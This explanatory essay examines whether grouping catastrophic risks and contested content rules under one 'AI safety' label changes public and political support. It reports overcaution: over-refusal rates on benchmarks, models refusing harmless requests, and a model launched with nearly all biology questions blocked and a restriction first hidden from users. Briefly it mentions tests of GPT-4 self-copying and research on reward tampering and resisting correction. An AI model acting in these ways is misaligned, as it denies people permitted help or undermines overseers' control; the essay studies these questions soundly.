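# One "AI safety" label for catastrophic and content harms: effects on public and political support

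## How "AI safety" came to cover both bioweapons and offensive images

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from artificial intelligence, but there is no settled list of the harms it covers. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (October 2023), a briefing for the first global summit on the subject, states that the term has no universally agreed definition. It defines the term very broadly as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, physical, psychological or economic, to anyone from a single person to the whole world.

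The term "AI safety" covers work on both catastrophic risk and content-policy harm. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI contributes to mass death or comparable damage through weapons, cyberattack or loss of human control. Content-policy harm is harm from a model's output, such as hateful text, offensive images, false claims or sexual material. Companies and governments have often presented the two as a single agenda, under one name, team or institute. People in the field disagree about whether this bundling brings work on catastrophic risk more supporters or creates opponents it would not otherwise have had. A gain or loss of support that comes from association with another issue is called a spillover.

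### Two requests that a chatbot may refuse

If one person asks a commercial chatbot how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily, and another asks it for a cartoon that mocks a religious minority, it may refuse both requests in nearly the same polite words.

The danger of the virus request depends on uplift, the ability that a model adds to what someone trying to do harm could already do with existing tools. Information found in any library gives no uplift, but real help might let a user start an epidemic that kills millions of people, most of them far from any intended target. How much uplift models give is an empirical question, and developers have treated it as unresolved. Jared Kaplan, chief scientist of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought that the newest systems might be able to help would-be terrorists engineer a pandemic, according to Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers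 Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic described the extra protections it switched on for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific education.

The cartoon does harm on a smaller scale. It insults the people it depicts and may feed hostility towards them, which in extreme cases ends in violence. But one picture rarely kills anyone, and the company can withdraw it, apologise and retrain the model. Nearly all requests about viruses lead to no attack, so the case for refusing them rests on a small chance of an enormous loss, whereas a model that draws an offensive picture has already produced the offensive content.

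The two requests differ even more in how much political agreement there is about them. Parties can argue about how likely an AI-assisted epidemic is and how much prevention should cost, but no party thinks an epidemic would be good. People disagree about whether the cartoon is harmful at all. Some voters see an insult that a decent company would not produce. Others see satire, and some of them think the harm lies in the refusal, because a company has decided what they may joke about. Anthropic's rules for Claude reflect part of this difference. They list giving significant uplift to a bioweapons attack among the "hard constraints", things the model must never do, and let the model judge most other harms case by case.

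Some content rules have support in both parties. Few people of any party defend sexual images of children, or fake nude pictures of a real woman who never agreed to them. In April 2025 the US House of Representatives voted 409 to 2 to pass the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, named the mental health of young people, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers by algorithm as other issues with some support in both parties. Rules on bias, misinformation and offensive images are more contested, and grouping bioweapons with them under one label may have a different effect from grouping bioweapons with the protection of children.

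### The research usage: accidents and extinction

According to Albergotti, for most of the decade before 2024, "AI safety" was a colloquial term used by a small group of people who worried about catastrophic and largely theoretical risks. People who studied algorithmic bias or surveillance saw their fields as separate.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), the best-known agenda from that period, is narrower than either present-day use of the term. It covers accidents, in which a designer has one objective in mind and the system produces harmful, unexpected results. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean. It might throw away a stray phone with the sweet wrappers because its owners cannot check every decision, try a wet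 mop on an electrical socket while learning, or carry habits from the office onto a factory floor where they are dangerous. The six researchers knew of the literature on superintelligent machines but chose not to base their argument on it, because they thought extreme scenarios led to needless speculation.

Near its end, the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists "related problems" that include privacy, fairness, security and abuse, meaning the misuse of machine learning to attack or harm people. Under that scheme, a request for help with a pathogen would count as abuse, and a demeaning picture would fall under fairness, if anywhere. Neither belonged to the core of AI safety in 2016. Both became part of it later, so the history does not support the claim that "AI safety" was originally about bioweapons and only later extended to offensive images.

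Other researchers defined AI safety differently. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, observed that problems of fairness, accountability and transparency mostly pose no direct risk to people's bodies or property and are therefore "not often considered AI safety problems". They also found "safety" too broad for their purpose, because it covers failures that don't threaten the species, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. They used "existential safety" to refer to preventing human extinction. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) instead defined the whole field by long-term risks from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's.

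Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics remained mostly separate during the years when companies and governments put the two subjects under one heading, even where their work overlapped. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their vocabulary, then mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of the links between co-authors joined people in the same category. The division is less clean than that figure suggests, because just over half of the authors with two or more papers had used vocabulary from both fields.

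### The platform usage: from fraud to offensive language

The word "safety" has a separate history at internet companies. In 1999 the auction site eBay announced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program", which offered customer support and easier access to escrow. In 2002 it hired a former federal prosecutor to run a team that looked for fraud before buyers paid. Cryst, Grossman and colleagues explain in *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety* that "trust" meant trust among users and between users and eBay, and "safety" meant keeping users safe.

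Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"*, draws on internal company documents to give a less innocent account. Many early users had hoped that online communities would govern themselves. When eBay went public, it wanted central control, and the language of trust and safety gave it a moral justification by presenting its vigilance as protection for users. Other platforms then adopted both the practice and the phrase. If Guarna is right, the suspicion that "safety" is a polite word for control has roots much older than chatbots.

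By the time chatbots arrived, "trust and safety" was what the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Introduction to Trust & Safety* calls an "umbrella term" for the teams that protect users from harmful and unwanted experiences. It already covered both rules that nearly everyone accepts and rules that split the parties. The priority topics that Cryst and colleagues set for their journal range from child exploitation, suicide, terrorism and fraud to hate speech and misinformation.

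Engineers who built conversational programs adopted this sense of the word. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), which appeared two years before ChatGPT, treated a chatbot as safe if it did not use offensive language. The team, at Facebook AI Research, paid people to goad chatbots into unsafe replies and collected 5,784 conversations. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those. The team trained a classifier, a program that sorts messages into safe and unsafe, and used it to replace unsafe replies with a stock apology or a change of subject. They also steered the bot away from sensitive topics such as politics and religion. None of this work concerned weapons or machines escaping control.

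### One list of harms after ChatGPT

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it appended a "system card", an account of the model's risks and the company's precautions, to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The card listed both content harms and potentially catastrophic ones under the heading "safety challenges". Its twelve risks included hateful and sexual content, harms of representation (such as stereotypes), disinformation, the proliferation of weapons, cybersecurity and "risky emergent behaviors". More than fifty outside experts tested the model, from fields including fairness research, alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), industry trust and safety, biological risk and nuclear risk. One group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that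 it probably could not yet.

OpenAI's published examples show that it treated the two kinds of harm together. In one, the released model declines to explain how to make a dangerous chemical at home. In another, it declines to write jokes about a friend's boyfriend who is Muslim and uses a wheelchair. The company had a practical reason to combine them, because the same training method teaches a model to refuse both kinds of request. A developer preparing a single release therefore had little reason to set up two programmes.

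OpenAI also anticipated some of these problems in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Beside the refused jokes, it remarked that "assuming offensiveness can itself be offensive", and elsewhere it warned that a model might refuse to write discriminatory material about one group but comply for another. Within a year, Google faced a very similar complaint.

### What the British and American institutes were to do

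Governments took up the label in the autumn of 2023 and at first focused on a narrow set of risks. The briefing for the summit at Bletchley Park defined AI safety very broadly but limited the programme to misuse, such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. The UK government left misinformation, bias and discrimination to other international processes and to each country's domestic policy, while insisting that it did not mean to minimise them.

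US Vice President Kamala Harris objected to that order of priorities in London on 1 November, the first day of the summit. Her choice of words was deliberate, since a note from her office listed "Defining AI Safety" as one of the speech's aims (The American Presidency Project, 2023). In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) granted that AI-made bioweapons and cyberattacks could threaten humanity. She then asked whether other harms were not also "existential" for the people affected: a pensioner who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, a father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and a public that cannot tell fact from fiction. She argued that AI safety had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". Her list does not distinguish the deepfake threat,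 which hardly anyone would defend, from bias and misinformation, which divide the parties.

In the same speech she announced the United States AI Safety Institute. Its tasks, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), included evaluating dangerous capabilities and writing technical guidance on algorithmic discrimination, privacy and watermarks for AI-generated content. The U.S. Department of Commerce, the institute's parent department, described a similar mix in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), which included standards for testing models and for authenticating content.

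Britain launched its own institute the next day. According to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, the body had already existed for some months, first as the Foundation Model Taskforce and then as the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its new name was the first to include "safety". The institute's remit was much wider than the summit's. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four areas for early tests: dual-use capabilities (those that can be used for good or harm), societal impacts, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of control.

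| Subject | Bletchley summit | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattack | Main focus | Tests of biological, chemical and cyber capabilities | Tests of "dangerous capabilities", with no list |
| Loss of control | Main focus | Tests for deception and self-copying | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | A matter for other forums | Tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination | Guidance on algorithmic discrimination |
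| False or misleading content | A matter for other forums | Tests for large-scale disinformation, in the same group as weapons | Guidance on watermarks and authentication |
| Privacy | Not named | Tests for privacy harms | Guidance on privacy-preserving methods |

Nelson told Albergotti that the British AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow a term that had always been broad, and that American policy had kept the older meaning. The founding documents only partly support her account. The summit was narrow, and the British institute covered only the most advanced systems, but its mandate explicitly included bias and discrimination. It also announced in a progress report that Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, was joining as research director for societal impacts. The British and American institutes, both later renamed without the word "safety", therefore started out handling both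 catastrophic risk and contested content questions.

### The Gemini images

Three months later, an image generator became the standard example for critics of the broad label. At the beginning of February 2024, Google added a tool to its Gemini chatbot that could draw people. The pictures that caused outrage included Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and the tool also appeared to refuse to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke", according to Morris's *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (2024). Google stopped the tool from drawing people at all.

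Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the tool to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. It had also tuned the tool to show a range of people, so that users anywhere in the world who asked for football players would not see only one ethnicity. But this second tuning did not account for requests where a range made no sense, such as a historical scene. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted to exclude any group.

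The same tuning therefore included a rule against explicit images and a rule about ethnic variety, though only the variety rule caused a major scandal. Raghavan did not call that rule a safety measure, but others did. Two weeks after the apology, Albergotti reported that decisions about which ethnicities an image generator should include now counted as AI safety, and that Google had moved 90% of an AI ethics group into its Trust and Safety team. He also spoke to someone who had attended a panel of the committee that advises the White House on AI. This person worried that the wide definition lumped "inherently political concepts like content moderation" together with non-political work on bioweapons, and that "AI safety" might become a synonym for what conservatives call "woke AI".

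That was a forecast by people with a stake in the outcome. The Gemini affair shows that anyone who wanted to make the association could do so, but it doesn't show whether any voter or legislator cared less about bioweapons afterwards.

### What "support" can mean

The worried insiders feared partly for legitimacy, the general belief that an institution or agenda is proper and deserves its authority. *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), the standard account by the sociologist Mark Suchman, defines it as a generalised perception that an organisation's actions are desirable or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of the society around it. "Generalised" distinguishes legitimacy from approval of one decision. An organisation with a good history can survive an unpopular act, and people give little credit to an organisation they have come to distrust, even when it does something popular. Suchman also wrote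 that an audience may accept an organisation because it serves their interests, because they judge its work to be right, or because they take its existence for granted. An institute that tests models for weapons uplift might draw on all three. If people come to think of it as an arbiter of offensive pictures, the belief that its work is right is the most exposed, because people disagree about that moral judgement.

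Legitimacy is hard to observe directly, so claims about "support" for AI safety usually rest on one of three other things. Public opinion is what people tell pollsters about a risk or a policy. Political backing is what legislators and ministers vote for, fund or defend. Institutional survival is whether a body such as the British or American institute keeps its budget, staff and task. A policy or institute can have one of these without the others. A large majority may favour testing AI models but not care enough to punish a politician who abolishes it, and an institute may keep its scientists and budget under a new name even though the public has never heard of it. Even if bundling left poll numbers unchanged, it could still do harm in a legislature.

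There are three main positions on what to do about the label. Some people, including the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, want a separate term for preventing catastrophe, so that disputes over bias and offensive images cannot damage that effort. Others, including Nelson, want one broad agenda. They argue that present and future harms belong together and that combining the two strengthens work on both. A third group would call catastrophic risk a security issue, because they expect governments of any party to act on security.

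## The case for separate names

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti in March 2024 that he wanted separate names for the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" and the project of making sure that banks' AI systems make fair loans. He thought it "usually foolish" to broaden a definition, because different problems usually need different thinking. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group known for its work on extinction risk, took a milder position in the same article, saying that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes. He guessed that "safety" could not cover much more before people would need other adjectives.

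Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund and a frequent critic of content moderation, was ruder. He saw an obvious difference between protecting civilisation and checking whether enough women in headscarves appear when someone asks for a picture of a car mechanic. He thought the confusion between the two was deliberate and benefited people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

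The fullest version of the argument dates from September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. Yitz (2022) made it in *Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater, Causing Reputational Damage*, addressed to readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss catastrophic risk from AI. Yitz suspected that companies blocked content mainly to protect themselves from liability and then presented this as protecting users. One example was OpenAI's ban on using its image generator, DALL-E, to make or edit realistic faces. Yitz compared such measures to the "hygiene theater" of the COVID-19 pandemic, precautions that were mostly for show and that reduced trust in public health institutions. Yitz argued that the more often companies called censorship "safety", the more readily people would dismiss the whole field. Yitz allowed that most people accept blocks on plainly illegal material such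 as child pornography, so the complaint was about contested content rules.

Together, these remarks suggest that work on catastrophic risk loses more than it gains from a shared label. That work needs support that outlasts any one government. Sharing a label with work on bioweapons may make a rule about offensive images seem more serious, but the bioweapons work gains little and may attract the rule's opponents. The label could do damage through association, dilution, false alarms, or competition for staff and attention. These mechanisms are distinct, so evidence against one doesn't rule out the others.

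### Association

People who dislike a content rule can come to oppose an "AI safety" bill by association. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a joke, the chatbot declines, and the company explains that it takes safety seriously. Months later the same person hears about a bill on "AI safety". They have no time to read it, so they judge it by the chatbot's refusal and oppose it. A legislator who expects many voters to react like this avoids the bill, even if it deals only with bioweapons. Edward Pascal, in a comment on Yitz's post, wrote that paternalism without consent often ends in open hostility to an organisation, and that "the blast radius can get wide".

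The post's evidence was thin, consisting of five tweets that Yitz had picked more or less at random from a search. One commenter noted that none had even 1,000 likes, and another could find two opposing tweets for each one. Yitz replied that politicians care about general perception, and would have a strong reason not to work with the field if Silicon Valley came to see it as a group of "partisan, paternalistic censors".

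Daniel Paleka asked a harder question in the same discussion: which influential people understand both kinds of work, dislike content rules, would support preventing a catastrophe, and still confuse the two? Solana dislikes content rules as much as anyone, and he told the two apart easily. But Paleka's description is too demanding. People can associate the two subjects without understanding both, and those who know little about either are probably the most likely to do so.

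Another reply is that opponents of regulation will attack any name. A company that does not want the government to test its models has the same reason to object whatever the tests are for. Supporters of separate names can accept this and still worry that a shared name will add opponents who don't object to tests for bioweapons but resent companies that police jokes. The closest real case is probably the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which also worked to counter false claims about elections.

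An experiment could test the mechanism directly. Researchers would show people who dislike content moderation the same bill on testing AI models for bioweapons risks. Half would see it under the title "AI safety" and half under a title they had never seen in a chatbot's refusal. Equal support in both halves would be evidence against the association mechanism, at least among the public. The mechanism would also be less plausible if legislators who attack content rules kept voting for catastrophic-risk bills with "safety" in the title.

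### Dilution

Using "safety" for both kinds of harm can dilute the term even if no one is angry about it. If the word can mean anything from human extinction to an awkward joke, listeners learn little from it about how much is at stake, and warnings that use it lose their urgency.

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam described a similar process, which he called "concept creep". *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) explains that concepts of harm such as trauma, bullying and prejudice can spread horizontally, to new kinds of harm, and vertically, to milder ones. "AI safety" has spread both ways. It covers unfair loans, which are a different kind of harm from robot accidents, and offensive cartoons, which are far milder than epidemics. The comparison is imperfect because Haslam was describing single concepts that grow,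 whereas "AI safety" gained much of its range when researchers' use of the term met internet platforms' use of it. Raemon, another commenter on Yitz's post, thought the two definitions had "accidentally bumped into each other".

Experimental evidence suggests that milder examples change how people see a harm. In *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious*, Dakin, McGrath and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 1,819 Americans. Participants learned about marginal, severe or mixed examples of workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment. The researchers predicted that people who saw marginal examples would take the harm less seriously than people who saw severe ones, and they found that broadened concepts of harm did appear less serious.

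How far this applies to AI depends on what people see besides the label. A participant who has just read about mild bullying is judging bullying in general, whereas a legislator voting on a bill about pathogens can see the word "pathogen". Dilution should therefore do most harm where only the label appears, as in an institute's name, a budget line or a poll question about "AI safety". *A Multidimensional Framework*, from Haslam's own research programme, also gives the other side some support. It describes the consequences of concept creep as "mixed blessings", because a broader concept can trivialise harms but can also help people recognise major ones and seek redress.

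Aviation safety covers both coffee burns and mid-air collisions, and patient safety covers both bedsores and fatal overdoses, without leading people to think the larger harms are trivial. Defenders of the broad "AI safety" label can cite these fields as a good answer to the claim that one term cannot cover both small and large harms. The comparison is weaker against the complaint about contested content rules, because airlines and passengers agree that a burn is bad, while people disagree about which AI content is harmful. Small and large harms in the older fields also often share causes, so a minor incident can warn of a major one, and it is harder to argue that an offensive picture warns of an epidemic in the same way.

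A broad label can also contain narrower terms. Google DeepMind uses "severe harm" for incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity", according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The term covers human extinction but not a self-driving car crash, and the company leaves the exact threshold to society. This approach is close to what Aguirre recommended, and it doesn't require renaming a field or an institute.

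Asking for a narrower term also carries a political risk. Haslam did not expect his paper to attract much notice outside psychology, but it drew him into the culture wars (McBain 2022, *How "trauma" became a front in the culture war*). In a reply to Haslam, Niemi and Young (2016) agreed with him that worries about expanding concepts of harm often seem to reflect conservative views, and worries about shrinking them liberal ones. A campaign to stop counting bias as an "AI safety" issue could therefore look partisan to people concerned about bias, even if its organisers don't intend it to be.

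The test for dilution is simpler than the one for association because it does not depend on anyone's politics. One group would read a list of AI safety work that covers weapons, cyberattacks and offensive images, and another would read the same list without the images. If both groups then gave "AI safety" the same priority and money, including offensive images under the label would not have diluted support for it.

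### False alarms

Most people encounter "safety" when a chatbot refuses a request, and never see a company test its model for weapons uplift. If the request was harmless, they learn to see safety as pointless obstruction. Yitz warned the field against becoming "the boy who cried 'wolf'" in the eyes of outsiders. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) points out that refusals embed moral and ethical judgments, so a refusal can also feel like an accusation.

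Researchers call the refusal of a harmless request "over-refusal". They measure it by giving a model requests that sound dangerous but are not. XSTest, one of the older test sets, includes questions such as how to "kill" a computer program. A second model then labels each reply. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used the three labels from OR-Bench, a larger test set: direct answer, direct refusal and indirect refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of replies labelled as either type of refusal.

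In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) applied this kind of test to 21 models with openly available weights. Many of the wrongful refusals concerned persuasion, political disagreement or other sensitive social topics. Meta's Llama-3-8B refused to help a user plan a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech. When another user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, it replied that it could not provide anything that might seem discriminatory.

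Companies run similar tests on their own products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results for harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, tested without the extra filters that the company uses in production. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) included those filters in its tests on an especially hard part of OR-Bench.

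| Measured by | Model | Requests | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 21 open-weight models | OR-Bench | 0.26% to 40.70%, depending on the model |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1, no production filters | Company's own set | 0% through the programming interface, 0.34% on claude.ai |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, no production filters | Company's own set | 0.09% through the programming interface, 0.47% on claude.ai |
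| *Door-in-the-Face Requests* | Claude Opus 5, with filters | OR-Bench-Hard | 23.6%: filters blocked 17.4%, the model refused 6.2% |

The two results for Opus 5 differ greatly, partly because the hard set contains trickier requests and partly because the filters account for almost three quarters of the higher figure. The results show that a model may almost never refuse harmless requests by itself while the product built around it refuses many. Researchers choose these requests to provoke mistakes, so neither figure measures how often ordinary conversations end in a wrongful refusal.

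The evidence is mixed on whether safer models must also refuse more harmless requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites an earlier finding that, across 32 leading models, the safer ones tended to refuse more harmless requests (rank correlation 0.89). Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no relation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests (correlation -0.03), and one model in their sample, Qwen-2.5-7B, did well on both measures. In coding, however, according to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones.

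The most conspicuous false alarms of 2026 came from safeguards against catastrophe. Anthropic was "deliberately more conservative" when it released Claude Fable 5 in June, according to a quote in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and expected to send some legitimate scientific and security work to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knowingly launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because a single misuse could be catastrophic. People who asked about their symptoms or lab results got answers from the weaker model. In August the company changed the filter, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests.

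Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with building advanced AI models, at first without telling the user. It expected this to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, but Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called it the "damaging part of the safety story". The company soon made the restriction visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". In an earlier disagreement, Yitz had advised companies to keep unwanted material out of a model's training, because users resent that less than a visible block. Ben Pace objected that hiding censorship was unethical and that companies should make it blatant so that users could trust them. Anthropic's method differed from Yitz's proposal, but the reaction to it supports Pace.

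These cases weaken the argument for separate names. In *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру* ("They expected a breakthrough and got censorship"), published on a Russian security news site, Antipov (2026) complained that Fable 5 blocked programmers' requests that posed no real threat. The safeguards were meant to prevent serious misuse, but he still called them censorship. If a bioweapons filter diverts someone's question about a blood test, that person has a grievance against bioweapons prevention itself, and renaming that work would not remove the grievance. Separate names would protect catastrophic-risk work only from anger at false alarms caused by other safeguards.

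Some studies have measured how users react to refusals. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) compared conversations in which the same model happened to refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. In seven of the 13 comparisons with enough data, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, and the other six showed no clear effect. Kireyev also cites a study by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on a site where people compare two chatbots' answers. A model won 36% of these comparisons overall but 8% when it had refused on ethical grounds. The user study in *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that users reacted most negatively to flat refusals and least negatively to partial help.

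All of these results are about users' opinions of a product, and many of the refusals involved may have been right. The false-alarm argument also assumes that annoyance with a chatbot lowers support for policies to prevent catastrophes. If people who are often wrongly refused supported those policies as much as similar people who rarely are, that would be evidence against the argument.

### Competition for staff and attention

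Albergotti argued that no agency or profession has the "bandwidth" to deal with every effect of AI. He asked readers to imagine that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs, check the safety of every product and cut carbon emissions. The mandate of the new US AI Safety Institute nevertheless ran from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Alondra Nelson answered in the same article that this breadth was nothing new.

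When staff are short, catastrophic risk might be the work that suffers, and two comments on Yitz's post suggest why. Paul Tiplady recalled the embarrassment after trolls coaxed racist tweets out of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, and argued that companies were responding rationally to the threat of bad press. But the press does not cover an epidemic that was prevented. Raemon thought that some newcomers hear the arguments about extinction and then turn to a nearer problem that seems "more tractable or interesting or politically expedient". A manager with both kinds of work on one list would then tend to put content harms first.

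Yudkowsky told Albergotti that most people in the field of AI bias scorned extinction risk, and he guessed that they were broadening every term for anti-extinction work to kill that work. The article gives no evidence for this. Internet companies had used "safety" to cover fraud and abuse long before chatbots, so the label could have spread without any such intent.

Work on content may even help with catastrophic risk. In the discussion of Yitz's post, ChristianKl suggested that researchers who train a model not to produce pornography might learn how to make models respect limits in general. Another commenter, cata, had heard the same from a manager on OpenAI's safety team, but could not tell whether it was more than a "nice-sounding idea". Later practice gives the idea some support. Facebook's researchers trained a classifier in 2020 to catch offensive messages, and classifiers now also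 restrict access to Fable 5's knowledge of biology.

Staffing records would be the best evidence of whether the two kinds of work compete for resources. If institutes with a broad remit put as many people on weapons tests as narrow ones with similar budgets, or if the broad remit brought in money that a narrow one could not have raised, competition would be no reason to split the label. A new name would not free any staff by itself, because the same overworked team could still be doing both jobs. An organisation could also fund two teams well without changing the name.

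## The case for one broad agenda

Alondra Nelson thought the people who wanted a narrower label had the history backwards. She told Albergotti that academic researchers first worked out what safe algorithmic systems would require, and that trust and safety teams at technology companies then built on that work. Both groups meant safety in a broad sense, so the narrow usage would be the more recent one.

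The record partly supports this. Besides the early usage at internet companies, there is the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published shortly before ChatGPT appeared, which dealt with discrimination and bias under the principle of "Safe and Effective Systems" (Wang, 2024, *Contesting AI Safety*). But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* left fairness outside its core, so not every early usage was broad. The older meaning of a word can also be the less useful one.

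Nelson's better argument is that making advanced AI safe includes reducing the risks to human rights, social justice and democracy. She made it in a July 2023 *Science* article with Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University. In a passage that Albergotti quotes, they wrote that unchecked digital technologies "are used to pursue power and profit at the expense of" those values. Lazar's short summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, describes the article as a case against a narrow technical approach and for "sociotechnical" safety, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it.

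This approach is also useful for catastrophic risk. Testing a model can show whether it will explain how to make a virus more contagious, but not whether a company that sells synthetic DNA would fill an order for the DNA needed, or whether anyone would notice the first patients. Safety researchers seldom write papers with people who study fairness and accountability. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a meeting that Lazar helped to organise at Stanford in November 2023 to get the two groups talking.

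### What safety researchers publish

One way to test Nelson's claim is to count what researchers have published. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) did this in *AI Safety for Everyone* because they saw three drawbacks in tying AI safety to extinction. This framing may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons. It may lead the public to think safety work deals only with extinction. People who don't believe predictions of extinction may also resist safety measures in general.

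The last of these is the association argument in reverse, with disbelief in catastrophes spreading to ordinary safeguards. Both kinds of spillover could happen, with different audiences. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* gives some support to the second kind. It describes policymakers as inclined to dismiss existential risk as overblown and speculative, and notes that they moved away from the subject at the 2025 Paris summit.

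Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of academic papers, Web of Science and Scopus, on 1 November 2023. They looked for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage in a system's life, such as design, training or deletion. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, did not clearly give the need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use. They read the remaining 383 in full, added their own keywords to each, and used the keywords to sort the papers by method and by the risk they addressed. This gave eight types of risk, which the table lists from most to least common.

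| Type of risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | The system fails on mislabelled, corrupted or unusual data |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can see how the system reaches its results, or that it violates privacy |
| System misspecification | The designers misunderstand what the system is for, or cannot retrain it when needs change |
| Lack of control enforcement | The system pursues goals that differ from what people want |
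| Unsafe exploration | A system that learns by trial and error does damage while it learns |
| Adversarial attacks | Someone manipulates the inputs or poisons the training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | The world changes and the system's training no longer fits it |
| Undesirable behaviour | The system tampers with its own reward or resists correction |

The few papers on extinction and superintelligence belong to the last and smallest group. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an account of the results for a wider audience, Kasirzadeh (2025) added that roughly two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested concrete techniques.

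The search method probably produced some of this pattern. "Robust" is a standard word in statistics for methods that cope with bad data, so a search for it will find many papers on noise and outliers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out LessWrong discussions and most papers that had not been peer reviewed, and much of the work on extinction appears there. Their search ended less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

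A bigger problem with using the review to defend the current label is that none of its eight headings is bias, misinformation or offensive images. Most concern reliability, which voters of every party want from a machine. The review is good evidence that safety research covers much more than extinction risk, but a reader could accept all of it and still want a separate name for contested content rules.

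### A field defined by harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, go further and explicitly include bias and misinformation. They defend a simple definition, the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They expect most researchers to agree with this when asked, but argue that two habits conflict with it in practice.

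One definition of AI safety treats the field as wholly or mainly about catastrophes from future systems. Another treats it as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies and controls hazards in things like aircraft. The engineering definition leaves out research that doesn't use engineering methods, including a lot of work on catastrophic risk, such as philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power. Supporters of a broad agenda do not all agree about the engineering view. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want to place AI safety within the older tradition of technological safety, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that defining the field this way would exclude too much.

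They ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, and don't defend the Safety Conception as an accurate account of how people use the term. They judge each candidate by whether it explains what unites the field's typical research and whether it helps to reduce harm.

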